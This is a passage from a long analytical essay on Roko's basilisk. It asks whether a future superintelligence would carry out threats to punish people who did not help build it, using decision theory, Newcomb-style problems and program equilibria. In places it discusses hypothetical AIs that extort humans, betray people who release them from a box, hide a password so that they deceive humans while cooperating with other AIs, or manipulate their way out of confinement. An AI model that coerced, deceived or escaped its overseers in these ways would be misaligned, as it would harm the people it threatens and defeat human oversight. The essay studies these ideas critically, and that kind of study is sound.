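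But the extra person would have to comply because the machine's policy was sincere. Fear alone is not enough, since a person who complies out of fear of an imagined machine would comply just as readily if the real one were bluffing. The reader's objection therefore succeeds only if human choices are at least slightly entangled with the machine's policy, which contradicts premise 4.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which is also the easiest to dispute. According to *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, most of a superintelligence's mind has no bearing on whether it punishes anyone, so a person needs to follow only the reasoning behind the threat rather than model the whole mind, and that reasoning is simple enough for a human to understand. Raemon's post contains some support for this. It also reports the AI researcher Andrew Critch's view that advanced minds would mostly reach agreements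 through short proofs about each other, because simulations take so much computation. If a short proof is enough, following the reasoning may not require a planet-sized brain.

A person can follow an argument for punishing and still not know whether a particular machine will act on it. The April 2026 post considers a machine that runs through the argument in a sealed-off part of its mind, concludes that it should punish, and then discards the result. Its writer replies that, under logical decision theory, if the machine can rationally discard the argument, the person was mistaken to think it sound. That may well be right, but it does not make the threat more credible, because it means that the person misjudged what the machine would do, as premise 4 leads one to expect.

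This premise also applies only to humans, so the bluff argument doesn't show that AIs able to reason about each other could safely ignore each other's threats. One commenter under Raemon's post agreed that extortion between AIs and humans probably doesn't work, but worried about what would happen once AIs could reason about each other. Yudkowsky likewise allowed that two AIs with strong enough knowledge of each other might manage to cooperate with confidence.

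Premise 5 is needed because the machine might not be able to tell whose choices had been entangled with its policy. If it thought a few people's choices had been, but couldn't identify those people, it might find it worthwhile to punish everyone who refused. It might never be certain enough about a particular person to leave them out. According to the answer on LessWrong, someone once asked Soares whether a superintelligence could really put the chance of entanglement below 1 in 10²⁴, and he said yes.

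The original exchange was about whether an AI would reward the people who had released it with a single star system, roughly one part in 10²⁴ of the resources within its reach, on the chance that their decision had depended on its doing so. Soares guessed that a superintelligence willing to use a star's worth of resources to study humans could become confident, at odds of 10²⁴ to 1, that their decision had not depended on it. Those are the odds against about 80 fair coin tosses all landing heads, and evidence can build up in the same way. He also pointed out that people who had understood the machine would leave different traces from people who had looked in the wrong place. His figure is a guess about a mind that nobody has observed, but it shows that a tiny chance of entanglement doesn't automatically give the machine a reason to punish, because the machine might be able to rule that chance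 out.

### Whether the bluff would succeed

People who give this argument sometimes treat two conclusions as one, that the machine would not carry out the threat and that people would obey it anyway. The answer on LessWrong does this when it says the machine has no need to spend resources to extract value from someone who can't tell the difference. The premises support only the first conclusion. According to premise 2, the machine would gain if people believed in the punishment, but nothing in the argument implies that they would believe in it. Yudkowsky was more careful, and wrote that the AI would prefer to bluff insofar as it thought it could control people this way at all.

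If anything, the argument makes the bluff less likely to succeed, because a target who accepts the argument expects no punishment and has no reason to comply. If everyone accepted it, the machine would gain nothing by bluffing. It might then want to make a real threat, but if premise 4 is right, people could not recognise one, and the machine would still gain nothing by punishing them.

The machine also has very little control over whether people believe in the punishment. It does not exist yet, so it cannot send a message, and whatever people now believe about it comes from Roko and those who repeated his idea. To comply, people would also have to know what the machine wanted. Another reply in the same LessWrong discussion described two possible AIs that hated each other, each of which would punish anyone who had helped the other, so a person who believed in both would have no safe way to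 comply.

So far the bluff seems to have worked on few people. Raemon knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously, and reports that they get on with their lives without worrying about extortion. But the user who wrote the April 2026 post said in the earlier discussion that they might have to give in. The five premises have no bearing on how many others feel the same way, which is a question about human psychology.

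Only the first conclusion matters to someone who fears the punishment. If the machine would not punish refusal, a person loses nothing by refusing, however many others comply. The argument does not rule out that a superintelligence might harm people for reasons unrelated to a threat, but in that case having helped to build it would not necessarily protect anyone.

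## When carrying out a threat would pay

According to premise 3 of the bluff argument, the machine has a reason to punish only if the target's choice depends on the machine's policy, and even a slight dependence may be enough when punishing takes few resources. The threatener's potential gains and losses determine how slight the dependence can be. For a very rich machine, a dependence far too small to measure would be enough, so the bluff argument requires the dependence to be zero or extremely close to it.

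### The condition

Let p₁ be the chance that the target complies if the threatener's policy is to punish refusal, and p₀ the chance if its policy is to bluff. A sincere threatener gains B if the target complies and loses E if the target refuses, so on average it gets Bp₁ − E(1 − p₁). A bluffer loses nothing after a refusal and gets Bp₀. Sincerity is the better policy when

B(p₁ − p₀) > E(1 − p₁).

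The left side is the value of the extra compliance gained from a sincere policy, and the right side is the average loss from punishing people who refuse anyway.

Take B = 100 and E = 1 again, and suppose that 10% of people would comply with a bluff. Sincerity pays once p₁ exceeds 11/101, or 10.89%, so it has to raise compliance by about 0.9 percentage points. If 1,000 people heard the threat, a bluffer would win over 100 of them and a sincere threatener would need 109. The required rise shrinks with the cost of punishing:

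| Cost of punishing (E) | Compliance a sincere policy must exceed, if a bluff gets 10% |
|---|---|
| Equal to B | 55% |
| A tenth of B | 18.2% |
| A hundredth of B | 10.89% |
| A millionth of B | 10.00009% |
| 10⁻²⁴ of B | 10% plus about 10⁻²² of a percentage point |

In the last row, almost any entanglement would be enough to make the policy worthwhile, because the policy would need to change the mind of only one target in about 10²⁴, which is vastly more people than have ever lived.

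The difference p₁ − p₀ puts a number on entanglement. Fear that would be the same under either policy cancels out of it.

The condition does not include H, the harm to the target. H matters only through its effect on p₁ and p₀, and people who can't tell a sincere machine from a bluffing one will find a worse punishment more frightening from either. The punishment also doesn't have to hurt the target more than the threatener. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, rejects the common belief that credible threats require this, and the condition shows why they don't. A threatener that lost 500 by punishing could still gain from a sincere policy if it raised compliance from 10% to more than 85%, even if the target lost only 200.

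A sincere threat could also reduce support for the machine. Roko himself concluded that nobody should build a machine that would punish people in this way. If people could detect such a policy in advance, some who would have helped a harmless machine might work against this one. Sincerity would then be the worse policy even if punishing people used no resources.

Under this condition, a machine that could tell people apart would have a reason to punish only those who refused even though their choices depended to some degree on its policy. It would have no reason to punish someone whose choice had nothing to do with its policy. Someone who could read the machine perfectly, and who complied exactly when its threat was sincere, would never be punished, because they would have complied.

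A machine that couldn't tell people apart would have to choose its policy by the average result. Suppose that a few people are perfect readers and that 10% of the rest comply whatever the machine's policy. If E is a hundredth of B, sincerity would benefit the machine as long as at least one person in about 112 were a perfect reader, but it would punish only people who weren't. This is why the machine's ability to identify entangled people matters so much to premise 5.

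### What each decision theory makes of the difference

A causal reasoner treats p₁ and p₀ as equal, because people have already complied or refused by the time it decides whether to punish. The left side of the condition is then zero, so punishing is never worthwhile, however few resources it would use. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defends the same reasoning in Newcomb's problem.

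Neal makes an exception for a predictor that simulates the player's thoughts in full, because the player then can't tell whether they are the real player or the simulation. A simulated player's choice affects what goes into the box, so Neal thinks that even a causal reasoner should take only one box. A causal machine would have a similar reason to punish if it thought it might be a simulation in the mind of someone deciding whether to help it, but no human brain could run such a simulation.

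For an evidential reasoner, the difference is a correlation. The machine asks how likely people are to have complied given that it punishes, and how likely given that it doesn't. A common cause can produce such a correlation without any link between the two decisions. Imagine two equally likely kinds of society:

- In a vengeful society, 30% of people comply with threats from the future, and 80% of the machines people build are punishers.
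- In a mild society, 10% comply, and 20% of the machines are punishers.

An evidential machine that did not know which kind of society had built it would expect 26% compliance if it punished and 14% if it bluffed. This 12-point gap is far more than the 0.9 points needed to make punishing worthwhile. But within each kind of society, people comply at the same rate whatever their machine does, so the gap disappears once the machine learns which kind built it.

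An evidential reasoner's reason to punish disappears once it knows who refused. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in the large one only if she expects the player to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing that both are full. An evidential reasoner who sees the million takes everything, because leaving the $1,000 would no longer be evidence of anything good. Such a reasoner would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the boxes before choosing. Similarly, an evidential machine would have to settle on a policy of punishing before it looked at any record of who had helped it.

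A logical reasoner leaves the $1,000 even when it can see the million, but it ignores mere correlations. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. If someone had bought a green one in Paris, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The correlation between the two societies and their machines is of the same kind.

But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence between a predictor and the agent she predicts without removing it. When punishing takes few resources, even a weak dependence is enough to make carrying out the threat worthwhile. The bluff argument therefore works only if people's picture of the superintelligence is so unconnected with its actual reasoning that it hardly counts as a model, even a poor one.

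### The human as a predictor

The situation matches Newcomb's problem if the machine is the player and the human is the predictor. Complying corresponds to filling the opaque box, and the human complies if they expect the machine to give up a small amount, E, to punish refusal. The human therefore has to predict a mind stronger than their own before it exists.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives a formula that can be used to work out how accurate this prediction must be. If a player takes one box with probability p, a predictor with accuracy α predicts one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). When α is 0.5, the first term is zero, so the prediction doesn't depend on the player's policy. With prizes of $10 and $1, taking one box pays more on average than taking both only when α exceeds 0.55.

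For a threat, α is p₁ and 1 − α is p₀. With B = 10 and E = 1, the human's accuracy would only have to exceed 52.4%. This is lower than the 55% in Newcomb's problem because Newcomb's player gives up the dollar whatever is in the other box, while the machine loses E only when the human refuses. The threshold falls to 50.25% with B = 100, and is barely above 50% if E is 10⁻²⁴ times B.

So the machine could have a reason to punish if humans predicted it only slightly better than a coin toss would. People often do that well at things they understand poorly, which looks bad for premise 4. But a person can predict very accurately without any entanglement. Suppose nine out of ten possible superintelligences would bluff. Someone who assumes every threat is a bluff will be right 90% of the time, and no machine could change that person's choice by being sincere. Neal therefore requires Newcomb's predictor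 to be equally accurate about both kinds of player, and notes that a high overall success rate does not guarantee this.

Neal also describes how someone could build a modestly accurate predictor today. It would sort people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and look up how earlier members of each category had chosen. Groups differ in almost everything, so their choices would very probably differ too. Someone trying to predict a superintelligence would have no record of how earlier superintelligences chose.

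Even if such records existed, they might help only to tell one kind of machine from another. Soares drew this distinction in 2022 while discussing whether people could bargain with an AI they were thinking of releasing. He expected that people who read the code of many AIs would approve of the well-designed ones more often than the dangerous ones. But this has no bearing on how a particular dangerous AI should behave, which depends on whether people's decision about it, given its actual code, varied with what it would later do.

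An overall success rate can also be irrelevant to someone who knows how the predictor works. Neal discusses a story, by the philosophers Viger, Hefer and Viger, about a game-show oracle who is right 99% of the time. One contestant says that the oracle asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy, which she is. Nearly all her fellow students favour taking both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the oracle expects her to do the same and has left the opaque box empty. Similarly, if a superintelligence could see from a person's records that their expectations came from a story about vengeful machines, it would know that the person would have expected the same of a machine that never punished anyone.

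### Odds of one in 10²⁴

Someone worried about punishment may accept all this and still object that the chance of entanglement isn't zero. Soares replied that a superintelligence could put that chance below 1 in 10²⁴. His own text concerns a reward, not a punishment, and says "Frankly: yes", which the LessWrong account of the exchange gives as "Flatly: yes". His reply would settle the question of punishment only if several other things were also true.

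One of them concerns the size of the threshold. The figure of 10⁻²⁴ compares one star system with everything an AI could reach, but B is only what one person's help was worth to the AI. In the discussion of Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), one participant supposed, for the sake of argument, that a leading safety researcher's existence changed the odds of an AI takeover by 1 in 10 billion. If a person's help were worth that fraction of the reachable universe, and punishing them used up a star system, E/B would be 10⁻¹⁴, and the entanglement would have to be 10 billion times stronger than the original figure suggests. Punishing one person would presumably take far less than a star system, which would lower the threshold again. So nobody has shown that 10⁻²⁴ is the right number for threats, and the true one could be larger or smaller.

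The AI would also need enough evidence that the human had failed to read it correctly. Soares accepted that a human might have a better than 1 in 10²⁴ chance of reading an AI correctly, so the AI would have to rule out success from the traces this particular person had left. If it began by giving the person a one-in-a-million chance of having succeeded, it would need evidence as strong as 60 coins all landing heads to lower that to 1 in 10²⁴. Notes, messages and brain scans could supply a great deal of evidence, but the pieces have to be independent, because sixty signs of ignorance that all come from one misread document are worth little more than one.

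The hardest requirement is that the machine be equally confident in its own methods. If there were a one-in-a-trillion chance that its theory of what depends on what was wrong, interpreting more observations with that theory would not reduce the doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares have no finished theory of these dependencies, though a superintelligence might. Soares called balking at such small probabilities a very human reaction. He may be right when the probability concerns a plain fact about the past, but this is less clear when it concerns a contested question in the theory of rational choice.

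The machine may not need such confidence to leave people alone, though. A mistake in its theory would give it a reason to punish only if the mistake had hidden a positive difference between p₁ and p₀, and it could equally have hidden a negative one. One reader of Soares's argument imagined an AI that saw logical connections everywhere, even between its planning and the evolution of plants. People's decisions would then have some connection with what it did, but the effect would be like shuffling a deck already in random order. An AI that suspected a link but had no idea of its direction would have no reason to punish anyone, even if punishment used few resources.

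Soares's "yes" would therefore be enough to rule out punishment, but the bluff argument can hold without it, as long as the expected difference is below the threshold. A remote chance that punishing helped could be offset by an equally remote chance that it hurt, although nobody can show that the two would cancel to 24 decimal places.

In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, critics challenged Soares's use of 2⁻⁷⁵, about 1 in 4 × 10²², for the share of possible histories in which humanity survived. They argued that ordinary accidents, such as an important researcher falling ill, made a much larger difference. Soares replied that the figure was the threshold people would need to meet to buy a star system from an AI, and that he had never meant it as an estimate of their chances.

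### Punishment that costs almost nothing

The LessWrong user who defended the basilisk in April 2026 stated a condition very close to the one above. According to that post, the resources needed for punishment would deter a superintelligence only if it valued the share of the universe it used for punishing more than the resulting increase in the share of possible worlds that contain it. This is correct as far as it goes, since E would matter little to a machine with enough resources.

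But lowering E does not raise p₁ − p₀. The post's main evidence that the threat works is that many people remain deeply disturbed by it despite the arguments they have heard against it. A bluffing machine would benefit from the same fear, so this evidence suggests that p₁ and p₀ are both above zero, but not that they differ.

The resources used for punishment may not be the machine's main loss, either. The same post considers whether superintelligences friendly to living beings might attack a machine that tortured such beings. If the machine expected to lose even a millionth of its territory this way, punishing would be worthwhile only if it gained at least as much. A millionth is 10¹⁸ times as large as 10⁻²⁴, the share that one star system represents. The writer thought the real risk was probably far lower, because friendly superintelligences might be heavily outnumbered or too far away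 to reach the machine. Still, an expected loss of one part in 10¹⁵ would be a billion times the loss of a star system.

When punishment would take so few resources, even a slight preference would decide whether the machine carried it out. A commenter in the discussion *But why would the AI kill us?* argued similarly that the resources needed to preserve humanity would be so trivial to an AI that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh them. A machine that gained nothing by punishing would refrain if it were slightly reluctant to cause suffering, but would go ahead if it slightly liked causing it. If it liked causing suffering, its threat would be a warning in Parfit's sense, to which the bluff argument does not apply.

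In Roko's own version, the machine would be more than slightly reluctant to punish, because it was benevolent. It would count the victim's suffering as its own loss, so E would include much of H and would not be negligible, however large the machine's resources. It would also count the people it saved by existing sooner, which makes B larger.

### Punishing in only a few worlds

The April 2026 post also proposes that the machine punish in only a few randomly chosen worlds, which would proportionally reduce the average resources it uses on punishment. Whether this helps depends on how quickly the threat's effect on the target falls as punishment becomes rarer.

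Suppose that the machine punishes a fraction f of refusals, and that the extra compliance is also proportional to f. Punishing one refusal in a hundred then gives the machine a hundredth of the benefit for about a hundredth of the cost. The fraction nearly cancels out of the condition, which becomes

B(p₁ − p₀) > E(1 − p),

where p₁ is still the compliance that certain punishment would produce and p is the actual, lower rate. Slightly more people refuse than before, so the condition is slightly harder to meet. In the example, the effect of certain punishment would have to be 0.90 percentage points instead of 0.89. A threat that was not worth carrying out every time isn't worth carrying out occasionally.

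With the earlier numbers, a target who knows the exact value of f complies as long as f is above 10%, so the machine could punish 11% of refusals and deter these people just as well with about a ninth of the resources. *Randomization of Threats and Promises*, a RAND paper, describes using chance in this way to divide up threats that are otherwise indivisible. In the mixed population described earlier, one perfect reader in about 1,000 would then be enough to make punishment worthwhile, compared with one in 112 if the machine punished every refusal.

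The machine could go further by making the punishment ten times worse and ten times rarer. This saves resources only if the worse punishment takes less than ten times as much to inflict. It also leaves less room for mistakes, because a target gains by complying only if those who comply are punished less often than those who refuse. If bad records led the machine to punish 5% of compliers as well as 12% of refusers, the gap would be only 7 percentage points, and a perfect reader would refuse.

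The second reply therefore works on humans only if they know roughly how often the machine punishes. That is harder than telling a machine that always punishes from one that never does, and someone who can't make the easier distinction can't tell a machine that punishes in one world out of a hundred from a bluffer. Because people often worry too much about small risks, rare punishments might have a large effect, but a bluffing machine would get the same effect without punishing anyone. Against people who know this little, punishing less often reduces the waste, so the least wasteful policy is never to punish.

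### Promises to someone who is guessing

Soares's 2022 argument about promises has the same structure. He imagined an AI that wants only paperclips and is locked in a box. A person holds the key and would release the AI in return for half of the universe. (Soares thought a real AI would manipulate its way out, but he set this aside.) The person studies the code without fully understanding it and guesses there is a 50% chance the AI would keep its word. A 50% chance of half the universe is worth a quarter of it, which seems better than they could expect from the next AI somebody builds, so they open the box.

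According to Soares, the AI then keeps everything. The person would have made the same guess about a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, so treachery doubles the number of paperclips without making release any less likely. Honesty would be the better policy only if people were more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a treacherous one. If they would release a treacherous one half the time, honesty could at best do equally well, even if they always released an honest one.

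If C is what an AI loses by keeping a promise, honesty is worthwhile when B(p₁ − p₀) > Cp₁, where p₁ and p₀ are now the chances of release for an honest and a treacherous AI. Someone who makes a promise loses C each time it works, whereas someone who makes a threat has to carry it out each time it fails, so a threat that everybody obeyed would lose its maker nothing. Neither this condition nor the one for threats holds if the other side is only guessing, because p₁ and p₀ are then the same.

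An AI might also behave honestly towards some partners and not others. Soares imagined one with a password hidden in a part of its mind that humans can't interpret. An alien superintelligence could read the password and prove that it had done so, and the AI would cooperate with it. Humans would see a system they mostly understood, apart from a few obscure parts, and the AI would betray them. Similarly, a machine could have a policy of punishing only those who had shown that they could read it.

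Critics accepted this argument for a gift of half the universe but not for very small gifts. One of them thought it fairly likely that even an AI indifferent to humans would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what humans wanted. This objection resembles the reply that punishment takes few resources, applied to promises instead of threats, and the answer is similar. If C is small enough, a weak dependence is sufficient, but if there is no dependence, the AI would need some other motive to be generous.

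Soares added that people who could verify an AI's future conduct well enough to bargain with it would have little need to bargain, because they could more easily use that understanding to build an AI that treated them well unconditionally. The argument applies at least as strongly to threats. Anyone who could tell from a future machine's design whether it would punish them would be unusually well placed to help build one that would not.

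## Whether a weaker mind can know what a stronger one will do

Premise 4 of the bluff argument is that a human cannot model a superintelligence well enough for their choice to depend on whether it would punish them. People could still know something about how such a mind would behave. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster cannot foresee the moves but can be almost certain of losing. But the beginner would expect to lose to any grandmaster, so the prediction doesn't depend on how this one plays. To refute premise 4, someone would have to show that people can know something more specific about a superintelligence.

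### What the target would have to know

Consider again Alice, who lives first, and Bob, the program that may punish her later. This time she has not seen his program.

Alice may know that the threat is conceivable, since anyone who has read Roko's post knows that a machine could punish people for not helping it. She would know this even if every superintelligence people ever built turned out to be harmless.

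Suppose she also learns that Bob follows a logical decision theory, that her help is worth 100 to him, that he would lose 1 by punishing her, and that he adopts a policy of punishing if and only if the policy gains him more than it loses him. She still can't tell what he will do, because his decision also depends on how much people's choices vary with his policy, which she doesn't know. She would also need to know whether Bob's choice depends on her ability to tell a real threat from a bluff, and what he has concluded about that ability.

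Two accounts of Bob fit everything Alice knows about his rule. In the first, she can tell what he would do, so he gains by being sincere, and she sees that he is. In the second, she can't tell, so punishing her would be a waste and he bluffs. She might even correctly work out that he is bluffing, by reasoning that she can't read him and that he will realise this. But she would have reasoned the same way about a Bob who did punish, so he would gain nothing by becoming someone who punishes.

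The LessWrong user who defended the basilisk in April 2026 noticed this too. The user wrote that if the machine decided it should punish, that decision would validate itself, and that the same could be true if it decided it should not. The user settled on punishment because people fear the idea, but they would fear it just as much if the machine were bluffing.

The bluff argument requires the most specific kind of knowledge because premise 3 compares two policies. Suppose that 1,000 people understand Bob's rule perfectly but can't tell what he will conclude from it, and that 200 of them comply to be safe. Bob gains 20,000 if he bluffs and 19,200 if he punishes the other 800. People know the same things about his rule in both cases, so their knowledge gives him no reason to prefer one policy over the other. He does better by being sincere only if at least eight of the people who refuse a bluff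 would recognise a real threat and comply.

### A line of thought that the machine discards

A machine may reason its way to punishing people in a closed-off part of its mind, then discard the conclusion and punish no one. Similarly, a novelist may work out a murderer's plan, and a reader who reconstructed that plan perfectly would understand the murderer but still know nothing about how the novelist treats people.

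The April 2026 post's reply to this picture deserves attention despite the post's alarming tone. The post argues that the machine should punish people for not helping, because people who thought about the machine and realised it would do so would be more likely to help. It treats this short argument as decisive, and a human can follow it without understanding the rest of the machine's mind.

The reply then argues that a person who recognised the closed-off thought as a decoy would not be fooled, so the machine would gain nothing by running it. It also argues that, under logical decision theory, the machine can rationally discard the argument only if the human was wrong to find it sound. A human who reasons carefully should therefore reach the same answer as the machine.

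The claim that the relevant reasoning could be short is plausible. *Acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch's essay on agreements between advanced minds, explains why arguments can replace simulations. If two minds simulate each other, each simulation has to contain another simulation, and so on without end. Two minds that write out arguments about each other can avoid this regress, because an argument can refer to itself and still be finite.

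The point about the decoy is weaker. People who live before the machine exists cannot look inside it, so it does not need a decoy to mislead them.

The last step is correct, but it leaves open which answer the careful human and the machine would share. The short argument rests on the factual claim that people would be more likely to help if the machine really punished than if it bluffed. A machine with good records could check this claim and reject the argument if the claim was false. A human who had accepted the argument would then have been wrong about the facts, even if every inference was valid, and one who got the facts right would conclude that the machine would not punish. The reply therefore supports the threat only if people's choices already depend on the machine's policy, which is what the threat's defender needed to show.

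A further difficulty is that the post defines the basilisk as a machine that reasons in this way and that "countervailing reasons" do not stop from punishing people. The post later discusses several such reasons, including attacks by friendly superintelligences, rivalry between possible machines, and norms that advanced minds might share. A machine that fits the definition will, by definition, punish people. But to know whether a particular superintelligence fits it, a person would have to know how that machine had weighed all the countervailing reasons, which are not part of the short argument.

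The post concedes that the closed-off thought might work for a machine that follows evidential decision theory. Such a machine wants evidence that people in the past went through the same reasoning and helped it, and it might get that evidence by running the reasoning itself. It might then ignore the conclusion and save the resources. The philosopher David Lewis criticised evidential decision theory for recommending this kind of behaviour, which he called "managing the news".

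### When the stronger mind can read the weaker one

A superintelligence may be able to reconstruct from records what people expected of it and why. It would then be like a player in Newcomb's problem who, before choosing, could work out what the predictor had guessed. The AI researcher Gary Drescher proposed this version of the problem, and the LessWrong contributor Vladimir Slepnev presented it in 2011, in *Example decision theory problem*, as "agent simulates predictor".

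*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* quotes Drescher's statement of the problem, in which the predictor cannot simulate the player in detail and relies on a general understanding of how the player makes decisions and how much the player can compute. The player follows a logical decision theory and can simulate the predictor completely, which tells it what is in the opaque box. The contents then seem certain whatever it does, so it takes both boxes to gain the extra $1,000.

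The predictor can foresee this without simulating anything. She knows that the player will work out her guess, treat it as fixed and take both boxes, so she leaves the opaque box empty. The player gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. The player would have done better with a decision theory that takes one box here, provided the predictor could tell that the player was using such a theory.

Slepnev also described a simpler game, which Soares and Fallenstein retell in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). A human and a machine that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise neither receives anything. The human doesn't understand how the machine works but has heard that it is a very good predictor. So the human writes 9, expecting the machine to foresee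 this and write 1. The machine does, because $1 is better than nothing. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor gets the worse result.

A threat from the future can fail in the same way. The machine works out from its records what a person expected and what they did. It treats both as fixed, so it sees no reason to use resources on punishment. A person who understands in general how such machines reason can foresee this and refuse. With the usual numbers, the machine then gets 0. It could have got 100 if it had made a real threat and the person had been able to recognise it as real.

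In this case, the weaker mind knows that the stronger one will not carry out its threat. Premise 4 can still be true, because the person has predicted how machines of this kind behave without detecting any difference between one that punishes and one that doesn't.

This example also suggests an objection to the bluff argument. Decision theorists regard the player's $1,000 as a failure and would like a theory that earns the million. A superintelligence might have found one. It would then consider what a weaker mind would have guessed if the superintelligence had decided differently, rather than treat the guess as fixed just because it could compute it. The answer might give it a reason to punish.

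*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* models Newcomb's problem with a player and a predictor that both search for mathematical proofs about what will happen. The predictor puts a million dollars in the opaque box if it proves that the player will take only that box. In one version, the player's axioms are strong enough to prove that the predictor's axioms lead only to true conclusions. The player can then prove that the prediction will match its choice, so it takes only the opaque box and gets the million.

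In the other version, the predictor has the stronger axioms. The player has enough time to run the predictor's search and see what it guessed, but cannot prove that the predictor's reasoning is reliable. If the box is full, the player proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. If it is empty, the player proves that taking both pays $1,000 and finds nothing better. The player takes both either way, and the predictor can prove this, so it leaves the box empty. One commenter said that taking both might even be the right choice for a player with no proof that the predictor is consistent.

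A superintelligence would presumably have the stronger axioms, as in the version where the player gets the million. But that player takes one box because it has a proof that the predictor is reliable. A machine examining a frightened person's reasoning would need similar grounds to think that the person's belief about it depended on what it would really do. It might find that the belief came from a story and some guesses about decision theory. People can't deduce what the missing theory recommends, because nobody has written it down.

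It is harder to say whether a guess of this kind could still depend slightly on the machine's decision. Soares and Fallenstein ask how a change in an agent's decision should affect other agents that rely on an imperfect model of it, and say that no satisfactory account exists. This gap is a weakness in premise 4, because even a slight dependence could make punishment worthwhile when punishing takes few resources. It also means that defenders of the threat cannot show that the dependence exists.

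### Programs that read each other's code

Computer scientists have studied situations in which one agent's choice certainly depends on another's policy. In a program game, each player submits a program to play on their behalf, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, although other researchers had proposed similar games in the 1980s.

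The simplest example is CliqueBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets $10. If one player submitted anything else, the other's CliqueBot would defect, and the first player would get at most $1. Each player can therefore rely on the other to cooperate, even though they play only once.

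Tennenholtz proved that programs which compare code in this way can sustain any outcome the players could produce by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold them to (as stated in Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*).

A threat can work in the same way. Suppose one line of Bob's program determines what he does after a refusal, and Alice sends a program to decide for her. Her program reads that line, complies if it is "punish", and refuses otherwise. Bob gets 100 if the line is "punish" and nothing if it isn't, so he has a good reason to make a real threat, and he never has to carry it out. Entanglement is complete in this example. It shows what reading a threat would involve, though Alice might have done better to send a program that always refused.

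However, comparing code is a fragile way to reach an agreement. Caspar Oesterheld, who helped develop alternatives, explains why in an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Two copies of CliqueBot defect against each other if one has an extra space, or if one is written as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", although the meaning is the same. The players must therefore agree on the exact text beforehand.

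Superficial checks also encourage bluffing. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained some of those words and defected anyway.

### Cooperation by proof

Programs that look for proofs about each other don't need identical code to cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it, because it will never find a proof that a defecting opponent will cooperate.

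When DupocBot plays against a copy of itself, both copies find the proof they need and cooperate, provided the maximum proof length is large enough. The search seems circular, because each copy cooperates only if it first proves that the other will, but the result follows from a version of Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. The original theorem says that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can prove S itself.

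Payor's lemma leads to similar results by a simpler route. Let x be a statement, and let □x mean that x is provable. According to the lemma, if a system proves

□(□x → x) → x,

then it also proves x. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains this with a group of people. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and read □x as "the group has verified that everyone will cooperate". Then □x → x says that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it really will. The lemma's assumption is that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy. The conclusion is that it will cooperate.

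The proof is short enough to give in full:

1. If everyone cooperates, then the group is trustworthy, because a group that cooperates anyway also cooperates when it has verified that it will.
2. So if the group has verified that it will cooperate, it can also verify that it is trustworthy.
3. By assumption, a group that has verified this cooperates. So if the group has verified that it will cooperate, it does cooperate, which means that it is trustworthy.
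4. Steps 1 to 3 are themselves a proof that the group is trustworthy, so the group can verify this.
5. By the assumption again, everyone cooperates.

A human can follow this proof in a few minutes, which seems to support the claim that people could understand the reasoning behind a threat. But to apply it to a particular group, someone has to establish that the members follow the rule it assumes. For programs, this means examining their code, and LessWrong's page *Payor's Lemma* discusses agents that receive each other's source code. Alice can understand the lemma completely and still have no way to establish that Bob follows the rule.

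The lemma also applies less well to threats than to cooperation. Members of the group want to follow the rule because they all gain when everyone cooperates, but the target of a threat would be following a rule that leads to its own loss.

Uncertainty makes the difficulty worse. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, the AI researcher Abram Demski writes that cooperation based on Löb's theorem can break down when the two sides use proof systems of different strength, even if each has good reason to trust both systems. He thinks Payor's lemma is more likely than Löb's theorem to have a version that works with probabilities. Such a version would help agents that are unsure about parts of each other's code, but they would still need some evidence about that code.

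### Running the other program

Proofs may be impossible to find when the other program is a large neural network, whose code consists mostly of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. Cooper and colleagues therefore prefer programs that run their opponents to see how those opponents act. Such a program treats two opponents the same way if they act the same way, however different their code.

If two such programs ran each other, they would never finish. In 2019 Oesterheld solved this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies what the opponent does. If the opponent is the same kind of program, it may run the first one in turn, but each level has a 5% chance of ending the process. The process ends after 19 simulations on average, and each earlier program then copies the last one's cooperation. A player who always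 defected against this program would get $15 in 5% of games and $1 in the rest, an average of $1.70, compared with $10 for cooperating.

The simplest form of the method fails with three players. Each program has to run two others, so each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and by Cooper and colleagues' formula the chance that the process ever ends is at most about 5.3%. They solved this by having each program first choose at random how many levels of simulation to allow. The program then controls the random numbers that its simulated programs receive, so that they allow fewer levels.

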